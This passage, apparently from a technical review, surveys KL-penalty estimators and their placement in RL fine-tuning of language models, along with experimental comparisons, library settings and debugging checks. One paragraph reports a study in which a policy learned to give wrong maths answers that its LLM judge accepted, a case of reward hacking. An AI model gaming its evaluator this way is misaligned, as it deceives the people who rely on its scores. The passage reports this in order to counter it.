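On maths, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with the moving reference averaged 52.8% over six test sets, compared with 50.3% for ordinary GRPO and 43.0% for the starting model. Accuracy improved on all six sets, and so did the chance of at least one correct answer in sixteen attempts. With top-k KL, η = 0.99 also beat a fixed reference on the search task.

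With either kind of moving reference, the penalty no longer sets a fixed limit on the policy's total drift. It slows changes that increase reward, but if a bad habit keeps increasing reward, the reference will eventually have the habit too.

### A penalty with a ceiling

The gradient coefficient of MiniMax-01's penalty is π_θ − π_ref, which always lies between −1 and 1. It is 0.899 for the token whose probability rose from 0.001 to 0.9, and −0.495 for the token whose probability fell from 0.5 to 0.005. The k3 loss gives the second token a coefficient of −99.

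Because the penalty's updates are bounded, it can only offset a limited reward gap. When a token has a single alternative, the reward gap that holds it at its new probability is 2β(π_θ − π_ref). Raising a token from 0.001 to 0.5 takes a gap of about 1.0β, and raising it to 0.9 takes 1.8β. The required gap never exceeds 2β, so if responses with the token earn over 2β more than responses without it, the policy moves to the token completely. With β = 0.04, a reward gap of 0.1 would be enough. Under both KL penalties, the required gap grows without limit as the token's probability approaches 1.

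The formula also only makes sense for individual tokens. A 1,000-token response in which every token has a probability of 0.9 has a total probability of about 10⁻⁴⁶. The difference between two probabilities this small is practically zero, even if one is many times the other.

Liu and colleagues do not use this penalty in any of their experiments, and the sampled loss they print for it has a minus sign that reverses its effect. Minimising that loss would raise the probability of tokens that the policy already overuses. The loss should be the average of +(π_θ − π_ref) log π_θ, with the bracket held constant.

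### Leaving the penalty out

DAPO dropped the KL term to improve performance. *Scaling Up RL* summarises the argument that a model has to move far from its starting point to learn long chains of reasoning, and that a penalty on distance hinders this. Ackermann and colleagues add that the penalty slows training and may not improve the result.

Recipes without a KL penalty rely on other controls. The survey lists clipping importance weights, dropping prompts that carry no learning signal, and normalising rewards. None of these limits how far the policy can move in total from the starting model.

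NVIDIA's team kept a small KL penalty because they think the argument for removing it applies mainly to base models that have had no supervised fine-tuning. Their starting model could already write coherent reasoning, and the penalty, together with DAPO's techniques, kept training stable and prevented the policy from becoming too predictable. Zhang and Ba likewise found that training all of a model's weights led to collapse unless β was above zero. Lambert's group dropped the penalty in the terminal-agent runs described at the start.

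*Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* trains a one-layer network to find paths through a graph of 100 points. Without a penalty, the network's paths keep getting less varied even after it solves every training problem. Correct paths get a reward of 1 and wrong ones 0, with no baseline, so each update makes the correct paths the policy sampled more likely and the ones it missed less likely. GRPO's baseline removes this drift, because the advantages are all zero when every response in a group is correct. Responses can still become less varied on prompts that the model solves only some of the time.

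The risk is larger when the reward is easy to fool. Ackermann and colleagues trained a half-billion-parameter model on school maths, with a larger model judging its answers. The judge could see the correct answer, but the policy still learned to produce wrong answers that the judge accepted, and true accuracy collapsed. The policy gradient grew as accuracy collapsed, so they penalised its size directly instead of penalising the distance from a reference. Their code computes the gradient, shifts the parameters slightly along it, recomputes it, and uses the difference to steer towards flatter regions. With learned reward models, rule-based maths rewards and model judges, this did better than a KL penalty. It needs a second gradient calculation for each update, and the supporting theory assumes continuous actions, whereas tokens are discrete. The theory also doesn't rule out a wide, flat region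 where the reward is wrong.

Whether an open recipe keeps the penalty depends largely on the type of reward. RLHF recipes mostly keep it, while many recipes with checkable rewards leave it out. Lambert gives GLM-5 and Kimi K3 as examples of the second group, and Ackermann and colleagues add GLM-4.5 and Olmo. Zhang and Ba cite two 2025 models, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2, as large runs that kept the penalty. If both accounts are right, Kimi's developers dropped it between K2 and K3. These are all outside researchers' summaries and give no values of β, so they are better evidence of the trend than of any one lab's settings.

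## What experiments comparing estimators and placements found

Teams that publish a training recipe seldom say why they chose one form of the KL penalty over another, and few have trained models with several forms to compare them. Three studies did so with ordinary language models, each using a different algorithm, β and evaluation measure.

| | Models | Algorithm | β | Forms compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
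| Shah and colleagues, fresh samples | Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | RLOO | 0.05 to 1 | k1 and k3, each in the reward and in the loss |
| Shah and colleagues, older samples | Qwen3-4B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B | Dr. GRPO | 0.005 | the same four |
| Liu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math, 1.5B and 7B | GRPO | 0.5 | k1, k2 and k3 in the loss |
| Tang and Munos | Llama 3.1 8B | policy gradient | 0.001 and others | the correct reverse KL gradient, k1 and k3 in the loss |

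Shah and colleagues trained on MATH, a set of competition problems with 7,500 training questions, and kept the starting model as the reference. Their main algorithm, REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), sampled five responses to each prompt and compared each response's reward with the average reward of the other four. They excluded k2 because they wanted only common, unbiased estimators.

Liu and colleagues used about 7,300 maths problems and rewarded both a correct answer and the right format. Each update used eight fresh responses to each of 32 prompts, so the roughly 200 updates made less than one pass through the data. Tang and Munos used the MATH training prompts, as Shah and colleagues did, and sampled four responses per gradient estimate.

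### k1 in the loss

When k1 is in the loss, its average gradient is zero, so a run with it should look like a run with no penalty. The benchmark scores of Liu and colleagues matched this expectation. Below, "maths" is the average of six test sets, and "general" is the average of three tests of science and general knowledge.

| | 7B, maths | 7B, general | 1.5B, maths | 1.5B, general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
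| Starting model | 19.0 | 15.4 | 16.0 | 3.3 |
| No penalty | 41.4 | 54.1 | 31.3 | 28.7 |
| k1 in loss | 41.8 | 51.5 | 30.9 | 25.3 |
| k2 in loss | 29.6 | 24.5 | 24.0 | 6.8 |
| k3 in loss | 31.4 | 25.5 | 24.1 | 8.3 |

At 1.5B, the training curves with k1 and with no penalty were almost indistinguishable. At 7B, the two runs matched at first, then the k1 run suddenly moved much further from the reference model. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the noise that k1 adds to each update. The extra distance did not clearly improve accuracy.

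Shah and colleagues saw more instability. With k1 in the loss, Llama's training was unstable at every β they tried except 0.1. Qwen's was unstable at 1 and stable at 0.05. The paper is inconsistent about Qwen at 0.1, which is described as stable in the text but unstable in a figure caption. When its training was stable, Qwen performed about as well as it did without a penalty.

The noise from a k1 loss can be large when β is large. Suppose three of five responses are right. Under RLOO, each right response has an advantage of 0.5 and each wrong one has −0.75. A k1 loss subtracts β from all of them. At β = 1, the right responses end up at −0.5, so the update lowers the probability of every response in the batch, including the correct ones, and this effect cancels only on average over many samples. At β = 0.05, the right responses are at 0.45 and the wrong ones at −0.80, so the update barely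 changes.

Noise is a good explanation for the failures at β = 1 but a poor one for Llama's failure at β = 0.05, especially since the same model trained stably with twice as much noise. That irregular order looks like variation from run to run, and repeating each run with several seeds would show whether it is.

Tang and Munos isolated the drift in a toy problem, a choice among 100 options with no reward, where the only aim was to bring the policy closer to the reference. With k1 in the loss, the KL rose over time because the updates were a random walk. In their 8B runs, the k1 loss also had the highest KL at a given training reward, regardless of β.

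### k3 in the reward, and in both places

When Shah and colleagues put k3 in the reward, training collapsed partly or completely for both of their models at every β they tested. This fits the derivation, which shows that the average gradient of this form can point away from the reference.

Another of their experiments tests k3 without its faulty gradient. Adding a KL estimate to both the reward and the loss restores the correct reverse KL gradient when the samples come from the current policy. They trained Qwen2.5-7B for 150 updates at β = 0.1, once with k1 in both places and once with k3 in both, and compared these runs with one that used k1 only in the reward and another that used k3 only in the loss.

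The three forms with the correct gradient performed similarly, and all beat k3 in the loss on every task. k1 in the reward did best on maths, and k3 in both places did best on the other subjects. This comparison is the paper's best evidence that the gradient matters, because the estimator stays the same and only the gradient changes. The differences between the three correct forms' scores also give a measure of noise, because the forms have the same average gradient and their scores can differ only through chance or the variance of the updates.

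The run with k1 in both places is also relevant to the previous question, because it did well despite having all the noise of a k1 loss at β = 0.1.

### k1 in the reward against k3 in the loss

Only two of the four forms trained stably throughout, so the main contest in Shah and colleagues' study is between them. These are the relative gains of k1 in the reward over k3 in the loss after 250 updates at β = 0.05:

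| | Maths tests | Physics, chemistry and biology |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.2% | 19.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 15.9% | 3.7% |

The maths tests were MATH500, a sample of the MATH test set, and MATH², a set of harder questions. The other tests used college-level multiple-choice questions from the MMLU benchmark. Each score is an average over 32 sampled answers per question.

The gains are relative, so a 19.1% gain would take a score from 40% to about 48%. Averaging relative gains gives extra weight to tests where scores are low. Moving from 10% to 12% on a hard test is a 20% gain, and moving from 60% to 63% on an easier one is a 5% gain, so the average gain is 12.5% although the scores rose by only two and three points.

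Shah and colleagues stress the results outside maths. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a review of practical lessons from post-training, does the same, advising readers to put k1 in the reward and citing a large advantage on out-of-domain tests. That is accurate for Qwen, but for Llama the advantage was mostly in maths and small elsewhere. Results from both models therefore favour putting k1 in the reward, but they don't consistently show that it helps most outside maths.

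The larger doubt is that the grid of β values stops before reaching either form's best setting, since both forms scored best at the smallest β tested, 0.05, and worse as β rose. As β approaches zero, both runs become the same unpenalised run, so the gap between them must close somewhere below 0.05.

Part of the gap at a fixed β also follows from the choice of direction alone. Suppose a perfectly flexible policy gets a reward of 1 for a right answer, and its reference policy is right half the time. At β = 0.05, the reverse KL optimum is right practically every time and the forward KL optimum 97.6% of the time, a relative advantage of 2.5% for reverse KL. At β = 0.3, they are right 96.6% and 87.2% of the time, an advantage of nearly 11%. With right-or-wrong rewards, both directions give the same set of optimal policies as β varies, so these gaps only reflect the different accuracy each direction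 reaches at the same β, and would disappear if β were set separately for each.

The calculation doesn't model the actual runs, which stopped after 250 updates and applied k3 in the loss to single tokens, whereas the formula treats a whole response as one choice. It predicts less than half of the 6.2% gain for Qwen and a sixth of the 15.9% gain for Llama, so something else contributed.

Shah and colleagues measured Qwen's checkpoints on MATH and on the biology questions to look for an explanation of the difference in scores. The policy with k3 in the loss had a lower forward KL from the starting model, and the policy with k1 in the reward had lower entropy, meaning its outputs were more predictable. The researchers say that neither measurement directly explains the difference.

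Measuring forward KL was likely to favour k3 in the loss, since that is roughly the divergence this form reduces. Measuring reverse KL on the same checkpoints would have shown whether k1 in the reward also constrains the policy more tightly by that measure. Without that measurement, the higher scores don't show that it does.

On a code task, training without a KL penalty did best. Shah and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on 15,000 generated problems to predict a program's output from its input, or its input from its output, without running it. With β = 0.1, putting k1 in the loss or k3 in the reward again tended to hurt performance. Because the reward is checkable and the samples are fresh, all these runs compare how much different forms of the penalty hurt performance.

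### Training on older samples

The penalty helped when the samples were stale. Shah and colleagues also used an asynchronous system, in which some processors keep generating responses while others update the model. They set asynchrony levels of 5, 10 and 20, which is roughly how many updates the responses lag behind the policy.

The first task was Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. Qwen3-4B-Instruct trained for up to 350 updates with 16 responses per prompt. Training was unstable with no penalty, with k1 in the loss, or with k3 in the reward. It was stable with k1 in the reward or k3 in the loss, even though β was only 0.005.

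Qwen2.5-7B showed the same pattern on MATH at level 10, and the final model with k1 in the reward beat the one with k3 in the loss on every evaluation task. Importance weights for old samples apply to a penalty in the reward, but standard code leaves them out of a KL loss. So k1 in the reward may have done better because of its gradient, its importance weights, or both.

In a milder test, Shah and colleagues drew 1,024 responses at a time and trained on 256 of them per update, so the last update in each batch used samples that were three updates old. The stability ranking was the same as before, with k1 in the reward staying stable while k1 in the loss and k3 in the reward became more unstable than with fresh samples. For k1 in the loss, this fits the earlier calculation, in which the average gradient was no longer zero once the samples were old.

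### k2 against k3 in the loss

Liu and colleagues compared k2 and k3, the two loss forms that restrain the policy. With the 1.5B model, k2 kept a smaller gap between the policy's and the reference's log-probabilities than k3 did at the same β. Rewards and response lengths also varied less with k2, and entropy was slightly higher. With the 7B model, k2 again stayed closer to the reference, and k3 produced shorter and more variable responses.

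At 7B, scores instead favoured k3, which had higher reward and accuracy than k2 early and midway through training and finished 1.8 points ahead on maths and one point ahead on the general tests. At 1.5B, their maths averages were level.

Most of k3's lead over k2 at 7B comes from two of the six maths sets, and one of those, the 2024 AIME competition, has only 30 problems. On MATH500 the lead is 1.2 points, but sampling 500 questions gives a standard error of about two points. On GPQA, a set of 198 hard science questions, k3 got eight more right. k2 was ahead on one of the three general tests. Liu and colleagues report one score per setting without error bars, so the order of k2 and k3 on these benchmarks is close to random.

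They read k3's slightly better scores as a sign that it regularises too little. Yet the model with no penalty beat both by ten points or more on maths at 7B, and by nearly thirty on the general tests. In that setting any weakening of the penalty helps, and k3 weakens it only slightly. Neither k3's better scores nor k2's tighter constraint on the model shows which is the better penalty. A k2 run with a smaller β might have matched k3 on both scores and constraint, but β was 0.5 throughout.

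The comparison also depends on how distance from the reference is measured. Liu and colleagues measured the log-probability gap on the policy's own responses, which estimates reverse KL, and found a smaller gap with k2, which minimises reverse KL. Shah and colleagues measured forward KL and found that k3 in the loss, which minimises forward KL, kept the policy closer to the reference than k1 in the reward. For a single choice, k1 in the reward has the same gradient as k2.

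k3 comes out ahead at a different job. *A Unified Framework for Rethinking Policy Divergence Measures in GRPO* (2026) uses the estimators to decide when to clip an update, not as penalties. On Qwen3-1.7B, with a limit of 0.07, k3 was the best of those tested as a clipping criterion. Here the formula measures how far the policy has just moved, which is usually not far, and that is the case in which k3 measures well.

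### Comparing at the same distance

To compare the penalty forms independently of β, Tang and Munos plotted each run's training reward against its sequence-level KL from the reference. A form that merely penalises less ends further along the same curve, while a form that gives more reward at the same KL lies on a higher curve.

With Llama 3.1 8B, the correct reverse KL gradient and k3 in the loss produced similar curves at different values of β. With both, a stronger penalty reached the same reward at a lower KL. Tang and Munos suggest that the policy stayed close enough to the reference for forward and reverse KL to agree, and they expect differences in long runs where the policy moves further away.

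Shah and colleagues used the same model family and training questions as Tang and Munos, but found a 15.9% gap on maths. Both results can be right, because Tang and Munos compared reward on the training task at equal KL, while Shah and colleagues compared test scores at equal β. If putting k1 in the reward moved Llama further along the same curve of reward against KL, Llama would score higher at the same β, but the curve would look no different.

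Liu and colleagues' scores also fit that account, rising from k2 to k3 to no penalty as the distance from the reference grows. The forward KL measurements for Qwen fit it as well, since the policy that had moved further scored higher. The account is still a conjecture, because neither paper plots score against distance for each form over a range of β, and the test with k3 in both places suggests that correcting the gradient helps for at least one β.

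The out-of-domain gains are also consistent with a policy that moves further. In Liu and colleagues' runs, training on maths with no penalty raised the general scores from 15.4 to 54.1, so such a policy can improve on subjects it never trained on. Qwen's 19.1% gain therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model kept more of what it already knew.

### Far from the reference

The forms differ clearly when the two models start far apart. Tang and Munos tested this with distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one. They trained an 8B Llama policy only to reduce the KL between it and a 70B Llama reference, with no reward.

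The token-level loss with the correct reverse KL gradient steadily reduced the sequence-level KL, while using k3 in the loss reduced it only slightly. Including each token's effect on later divergence in the loss worked better than the best token-level loss. Results improved further with two ways of reducing noise, subtracting the average log ratio of the other responses in the batch and dropping the terms that pair a token with earlier divergence.

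Two things besides direction may have hurt k3's results. The plot shows reverse KL, which k3 in the loss doesn't minimise. k3's gradient also depends heavily on tokens that are likely under the reference but very unlikely under the policy, and four responses per update will contain few of them. In the toy problem with 100 options, where the policy could match the reference exactly, k3 reduced the reverse KL, but more slowly than the correct gradient.

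Tang and Munos also gave the options in the toy problem random rewards and started the policy at the reference. With the correct gradient, the policy moved towards the reverse KL optimum and stopped at a distance that shrank as they raised the number of samples from 4 to 64. With k3 in the loss, the policy moved towards the forward KL optimum instead, and more samples only brought it closer to that optimum.

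Distillation exaggerates the problem because ordinary reinforcement learning starts with the policy equal to the reference. Distillation results are therefore more relevant to a long run against a fixed reference than to the first few hundred updates.

### A case where only k2 worked

The estimator matters much more for diffusion language models. They start from a response of masked tokens and fill it in over many steps, so they have no next-token probabilities for a token-level penalty. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* treats the whole response as one choice and approximates its log-probability by a lower bound, estimated from two random maskings.

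The paper trained LLaDA-8B-Instruct, a diffusion model, to solve 4×4 Sudoku puzzles, with each estimator in turn as a separate loss:

- With k1, the reward rose at first, swung violently and then fell to zero. The KL estimate went far below zero, and the gradient kept growing.
- With k3, the reward stayed low, and both the estimate and its gradient showed rare, extreme spikes.
- With k2, the reward climbed steadily to the highest level of the three.

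k1 fails, as expected, because its loss does not move the policy toward the reference at all. k3 fails because of its exponential term. Suppose the policy and the reference agree about a response, but the estimated log ratio is 3 nats too high half the time and 3 nats too low the other half. k2's gradient coefficient is then +3 or −3, and the errors cancel. k3's is +0.95 or −19.1, which averages −9.1, so the loss strongly raises the probability of a response that needed no correction. The paper reduces this error by using the same maskings for both models, but cannot remove it.

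A KL penalty that is too strong could produce the same flat reward curve. In the successful method, the reward jumped at around update 2,500, just as KL surged, so the policy had to move away from the reference to learn the puzzle. The paper also gives two versions of k3. The main text has the standard formula, but the appendix inverts the ratio inside the exponential, and that version has no minimum at the reference. If the training code followed the appendix, the run provides little evidence about standard k3.

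Another ablation limits what k2 can take credit for. d1, an earlier method, works token by token with a rough substitute for next-token probabilities, and uses k3. The paper swapped in k2 and left the rest alone. These are the Sudoku accuracies at three response lengths:

| | 128 tokens | 256 tokens | 512 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 24.8 | 16.2 | 6.0 |
| d1 with k3 | 26.7 | 24.1 | 15.9 |
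| d1 with k2 | 26.3 | 23.1 | 18.8 |
| Whole-response method with k2 | 92.7 | 84.7 | 80.5 |

The swap made almost no difference. Nearly all of the improvement came from treating the response as a whole, which also makes the log ratios large enough for k3 to fail. For ordinary language models, the lesson therefore applies only to computing k3 on whole responses. A per-token k3 loss, as in GRPO, avoids the problem.

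### Long responses and normalised rewards

Zhang and Ba give the opposite advice to Shah and colleagues. For reasoning models and agents, which have long responses and reliable rewards, they recommend putting a per-token penalty in the loss, even though a whole-response penalty in the reward looks more faithful to the objective.

Response length may explain some of the disagreement. Shah and colleagues capped responses at 1,024 tokens in the MATH runs with fresh samples. In the earlier example of independent choices at 0.55 against 0.5, the summed k1 of a 1,000-token response has a standard deviation of 3.2 nats. At β = 0.05, this adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.16 to the reward, which is tolerable when the rewards for right and wrong answers differ by 1. With the same β and a 10,000-token response, the standard deviation of the noise is 0.5.

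Reward scaling also differs. Shah and colleagues used RLOO and Dr. GRPO, which subtract a baseline but don't divide by the group's standard deviation. Ordinary GRPO does both, and the division can turn small differences in KL into large advantages, as in the earlier example of five wrong answers. The good results for k1 in the reward come from algorithms without that division, so they may not carry over to ordinary GRPO.

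## Configuring the penalty in training code and checking that it works

Training libraries name the KL penalty's settings after the estimator, so a setting such as `k3` identifies how the code measures the divergence but not which gradient it produces. A developer can check the gradient with a small test before starting a run.

### The three forms in pseudocode

All three forms use the same inputs. Only `logp` carries a gradient.

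```
logp      log-probability of each sampled token under the policy
ref_logp  the same under the reference (constant)
old_logp  the same under the policy that wrote the batch (constant)
mask      1 for tokens the policy wrote, 0 for all others (constant)
```

k1 in the reward:

```
penalty   = constant(old_logp - ref_logp) * mask
advantage = constant(subtract_baseline(reward - beta * penalty))
loss      = -average(advantage * logp)
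```

k2 in the loss:

```
gap  = logp - constant(ref_logp)
kl   = 0.5 * gap^2
loss = -average(advantage * logp) + beta * average(kl)
```

k3 in the loss:

```
gap  = constant(ref_logp) - logp
kl   = exp(gap) - 1 - gap
loss = -average(advantage * logp) + beta * average(kl)
```

The averages run over positions where `mask` is 1. In the two loss forms, the advantage comes from the reward alone. PPO and GRPO replace `logp` in the first term with a clipped ratio, which has the same gradient on fresh samples.

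The `constant(...)` around the k1 deduction blocks its gradient. If the code computes the deduction from `logp` without `constant(...)`, the loss gains an extra term that acts as an entropy bonus of strength β.

An earlier release of verl, an open-source training library from ByteDance, uses `old_logp` for the deduction, as above, so the penalty doesn't change while the policy trains on a batch. Suppose the policy gave token A a probability of 0.8 when it generated the batch and gives it 0.9 now. The reference gives it 0.5. The deduction for A is still 0.470, although k1 has risen to 0.588.

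### Settings and defaults in the libraries

The settings below come from verl's *Config Explanation* (updated 1 October 2026), Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* (as of June 2026) and PyTorch's code for TorchRL 0.11. The settings for OpenRLHF, SkyRL and Prime-RL come from a version of Shah and colleagues' paper that cites work from 2026, and those three libraries may have changed since.

| Library | Penalty in the reward | Penalty in the loss |
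|---|---|---|
| verl | `algorithm.use_kl_in_reward=True`, `algorithm.kl_penalty="kl"` | `actor.use_kl_loss=True`, with `kl_loss_type` and `kl_loss_coef` |
| TRL (GRPO trainer) | – | `beta` above 0 |
| TorchRL | `KLRewardTransform`, now deprecated | k3, in `GRPOLoss` |
| OpenRLHF | leave out `use_kl_loss`, set `kl_estimator` to `k1` | `use_kl_loss` |
| SkyRL | `use_kl_in_reward=True`, `kl_estimator_type="k1"` | – |
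| Prime-RL | – | apparently removed |

verl and TRL both leave the penalty off by default. In verl, a developer who turns on the KL loss and changes nothing else gets k3 with a coefficient of 0.001. Its names for the estimators are `kl` for k1, `mse` for k2 and `low_var_kl` for k3. A plus sign at the end, as in `k3+`, makes the code report one estimator's value and use k2's gradient. The July 2026 version of verl's source does this in one line:

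```
kl = k2 - constant(k2) + constant(k3)
```

The two k2 terms cancel in the value but not in the gradient. `k1+` and `k3+` therefore train the policy identically.

The default coefficient for verl's reward penalty is unclear. The sample configuration in verl's guide sets 0.005, but the explanation on the same page gives 0.001, so setting it explicitly is safer. According to the guide, turning on the KL loss turns off the reward penalty, so anyone repeating the test by Shah and colleagues with the penalty in both the reward and the loss should check that both are active.

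verl can also adjust β towards a target KL, with the same limits on the error as the controller by Ziegler and colleagues. Its default target is 0.1. If that is an average per token, it allows 100 nats over a 1,000-token response, and if it is a total per response, it allows almost no movement.

TRL sets `beta` to 0 by default, and its documentation justifies this by citing studies that trained without the penalty. According to Mintlify's *grpo trainer*, a third-party guide, the library doesn't load the reference model when `beta` is 0, so the run can't measure drift from it. A tiny non-zero `beta` should restore the measurement with almost no effect on training, but it requires keeping the reference model in memory.

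k2 in the loss is less common as a ready-made setting. ModelScope's *Configuration Guide* for the Trinity-RFT library showed it in its sample configuration in August 2025, with no penalty in the reward. Liu and colleagues published code for it as a proposed change to OpenRLHF, pull request 797.

### A test on two tokens

The test runs the library's own loss on a hand-made batch. The tokens in the batch appear in exact proportion to their probabilities under the policy, which removes sampling noise, so the results should match to three decimals.

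1. Replace the model with one parameter z, the log odds of token A. Set z to log 9, so that the policy is (0.9, 0.1).
2. Make a batch of ten one-token responses to one prompt, nine of them A and one B.
3. Give every reference log-probability the value log 0.5, set all task rewards to zero and set β to 1.
4. Run the library's loss, backpropagate and read the gradient on z. A positive number means that a training step will lower A's probability, back towards the reference.
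5. Repeat with a batch of 99 As and one B at a policy of (0.99, 0.01).
6. Repeat with one A and four Bs, a policy of (0.2, 0.8) and a reference of (0.1, 0.9).

| | Step 4 | Step 5 | Step 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 in reward, or k2 in loss | 0.198 | 0.045 | 0.130 |
| k3 in loss | 0.400 | 0.490 | 0.100 |
| k1 in loss | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| k3 in reward | −0.202 | −0.445 | 0.030 |
| Fault: k1 in reward, deduction not held constant | 0.396 | 0.091 | −0.092 |
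| Fault: k3 in loss, policy and reference swapped | 0.144 | 0.019 | 0.178 |
| k3 in loss, with verl's earlier limits | 0.400 | 0.005 | 0.100 |

Checking only the first batch can miss an error. If the code fails to hold a k1 deduction constant, the first batch gives 0.396, which is easy to mistake for the 0.400 of k3 in the loss, but the result has the wrong sign in step 6. Swapping the KL direction by mistake is a real risk in TorchRL, because PyTorch's k3 function takes two sets of log-probabilities and their order sets the direction.

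The last row comes from the earlier release of verl, which limits each token's k3 to 10 for numerical stability. Above the limit, k3 is constant, so its gradient is zero. k3 reaches 10 when the policy's probability for a token is about 1/14 of the reference's. As that probability falls, the token's coefficient therefore goes to about −12.6, then drops to zero when the policy has almost stopped using the token. In step 5, this makes the penalty a hundred times weaker than the formula gives. The limit also lowers the logged KL to 0.286, when the true value is 0.637. The limit doesn't affect training with `k3+`, which takes its gradient from k2.

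Baselines and scaling can change the size of the k1-in-reward result. In step 4, verl's RLOO function gives 0.220 because it multiplies by 10/9 for a group of ten. That factor corrects a shrinkage that occurs in random batches but not in the hand-made one. verl's GRPO function gives 0.285 whether β is 1 or 0.01. All the task rewards are equal, so dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels β, as in the earlier example of five wrong answers. Setting `norm_adv_by_std_in_grpo` to false restores 0.198 at β = 1 and makes the result proportional to β again.

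One more batch tests whether the penalty on a later token affects the gradient at earlier tokens. It reuses the earlier two-token example, with one response starting with A and one with B, and the second token's log ratio fixed at 0 after A and 2 after B. The gradient on z should be zero for a per-token KL loss and negative for a summed k1 penalty in the reward.

### When the log-probabilities don't match the sampler

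If a run starts from its reference model, the policy and the reference are identical before the first update, so every log ratio should be zero apart from rounding. If not, the code is probably scoring the two models differently, for example at different temperatures or with different masks. This check can't catch an error that affects both models equally.

Temperature is one such error. Sampling software divides the model's logits by a temperature, and values below 1 make likely tokens likelier still. Suppose the sampler uses 0.7 while the training code scores both models at 1. The policy at (0.9, 0.1) then produces A about 96% of the time. With the reference at (0.5, 0.5), the results are:

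| | Matched | Sampled at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Average of k1 | 0.368 | 0.497 |
| Gradient, k2 in loss | 0.198 | 0.116 |
| Gradient, k3 in loss | 0.400 | 0.192 |

The logged divergence is higher than the true divergence, and the penalty has about half its proper strength. The developer can fix this by sampling at temperature 1, the default in verl and TRL, or by applying the sampler's temperature to both models when scoring.

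Top-p and top-k truncation cause the bias described earlier because the sampler can't draw some of the reference's tokens. A second problem arises if the training code takes `old_logp` from the sampler. verl's *训练配置参数与指标说明*, a Chinese-language guide to settings and metrics updated in July 2026, lists the sampler's default mode as `processed_logprobs`, which gives probabilities after temperature and truncation. If truncation removes 4% of the probability at a position and the sampler rescales the rest, two identical models appear to differ by 0.04 nats there. A thousand such positions would add 41 nats of error to a response's total.

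Masking errors change the strength of the penalty or add noise to it. The mask should leave out the prompt, the padding after a response, and any text that a tool returned, because the policy didn't generate those tokens. It should keep the end marker, since stopping is one of the policy's actions. If the code averages over padding, a 200-token response padded to 1,000 tokens gets a fifth of the intended penalty. In the earlier release of verl, neither the function that deducts the KL nor the GRPO function that sums the rewards applies a mask first, so the code calling them has to. A quick test is to add padding with extreme log-probabilities to the two-token batch, which should leave the gradient unchanged.

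### Symptoms and their likely causes

Some negative k1 averages are normal when the policy is close to the reference. With the reference at (0.5, 0.5) and the policy at (0.55, 0.45), the true KL is 0.005 nats per token, and about 6% of averages over 1,000 tokens are negative. Almost no averages over 100,000 tokens should be. If averages over that many tokens stay negative, the code may be subtracting the log-probabilities in the wrong order, or the samples may come from an older policy. For example, k1 averages −0.511 if the samples come from the reference and the policy has since moved to (0.9, 0.1). A smaller version of this effect appears early in every run that logs k1 on batches it has already trained on. k3 can fall below zero only through rounding, so a clearly negative k3 means the formula is wrong.

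When a few tokens cause gradient spikes, the usual reason is k3 in the loss, where a token's coefficient grows with δ. Printing the tokens with the largest δ in a batch helps distinguish this effect from a bug. If they are words that the policy has stopped using, the spikes come from the formula, and using k2 in the loss or verl's `k3+` will reduce them. If they are padding, tool output or the same odd symbol every time, they suggest a masking or tokenisation error.

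When KL climbs as if β were zero, the first causes to check are a penalty that the library leaves off by default and the use of k1 in the loss, where its gradient averages to zero. The limits on k3 can have a similar effect late in training, once the policy gives many tokens almost no probability. The code may also average the KL over tokens but sum the policy-gradient term. Rerunning the same seed with β ten times larger distinguishes these cases from a β that is too small, because a working penalty should visibly flatten the KL curve.

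The opposite symptom is a KL near zero while the responses have plainly changed. In verl, the cause may be reading the wrong metric. `actor/ppo_kl` compares the policy with the version that generated the batch, so it stays small even when the policy has drifted far from the reference. verl logs the distance from the reference as `actor/kl_loss` if the penalty is in the loss, or `actor/reward_kl_penalty` if it is in the reward. A recent reset of the reference also returns these two metrics to zero.

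With k3 in the loss, the logged reverse KL can also fall while the forward KL rises. For example, suppose the reference probabilities for three tokens are (0.50, 0.49, 0.01) and the policy moves from (0.45, 0.45, 0.10) to (0.70, 0.29, 0.01). The policy no longer oversamples the rare third token, but it undersamples the common second token more than before. The logged reverse KL falls from 0.145 to 0.083, but the forward KL, which the penalty is meant to reduce, rises from 0.071 to 0.089.

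Lambert advises that a very large KL usually means a bug or a broken model. A loss of zero, however, may not indicate a problem. The forum thread *Huggingface trl GRPO loss is always zero* explains that GRPO's normalised advantages sum to zero, so with one pass over each batch the logged loss is just β times the KL. With `beta` at 0, the logged loss is therefore zero even when the model is training normally. The advantages cancel exactly only if every response has the same weight in the average. For example, two responses with advantages of +1 and −1 and lengths of 100 and 300 tokens give a token-averaged loss of 0.5. The size of the gradient is a better sign that training is happening.

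### What to log

Reverse KL is worth logging both per token and per response. The per-token value can be compared across runs whose responses differ in length, and the per-response value is the one in the usual objective. If only the per-response value rises, the responses are getting longer. Logging k1 and k3 together provides another check, because k3 − k1 is the average of δ minus 1, which should be zero. A gap that persists over large batches means that the samples don't match the scored probabilities, or that the policy almost never generates text to which the reference assigns high probability. k3 is then unreliable.

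verl can compare the sampler's probabilities with the trainer's, but only if `calculate_log_probs` is on, and it is off by default. A growing gap means the samples are drifting away from the policy being trained. In the July 2026 source, the weights that correct for this gap multiply the policy-gradient loss, but the function that computes the KL loss takes no weights.

**Entropy** shows whether the policy's choices are narrowing, which a KL curve alone doesn't show. It doesn't show whether the policy has dropped mistakes or valid alternatives. verl also leaves this metric off unless the run has an entropy bonus or sets `calculate_entropy`.

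**Forward KL from reference samples.** All the measurements above use text from the policy, so they can miss an approach that the policy no longer uses. To estimate the forward KL, you can draw a few responses from the reference to each of several hundred held-out prompts before training, and store them with their log-probabilities. At intervals during training, you then compute the log-probabilities of the same responses under the current policy and average log π_ref − log π_θ over the responses.

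A rising forward KL isn't necessarily bad, since a policy that stops making mistakes must move away from the reference's wrong answers. If a checker is available, it makes sense to average the KL estimate separately over correct and incorrect reference responses. A rise on the incorrect responses is an intended result of training, but a rise on the correct ones means the policy is losing ways of answering that already worked, even if its accuracy is still improving.
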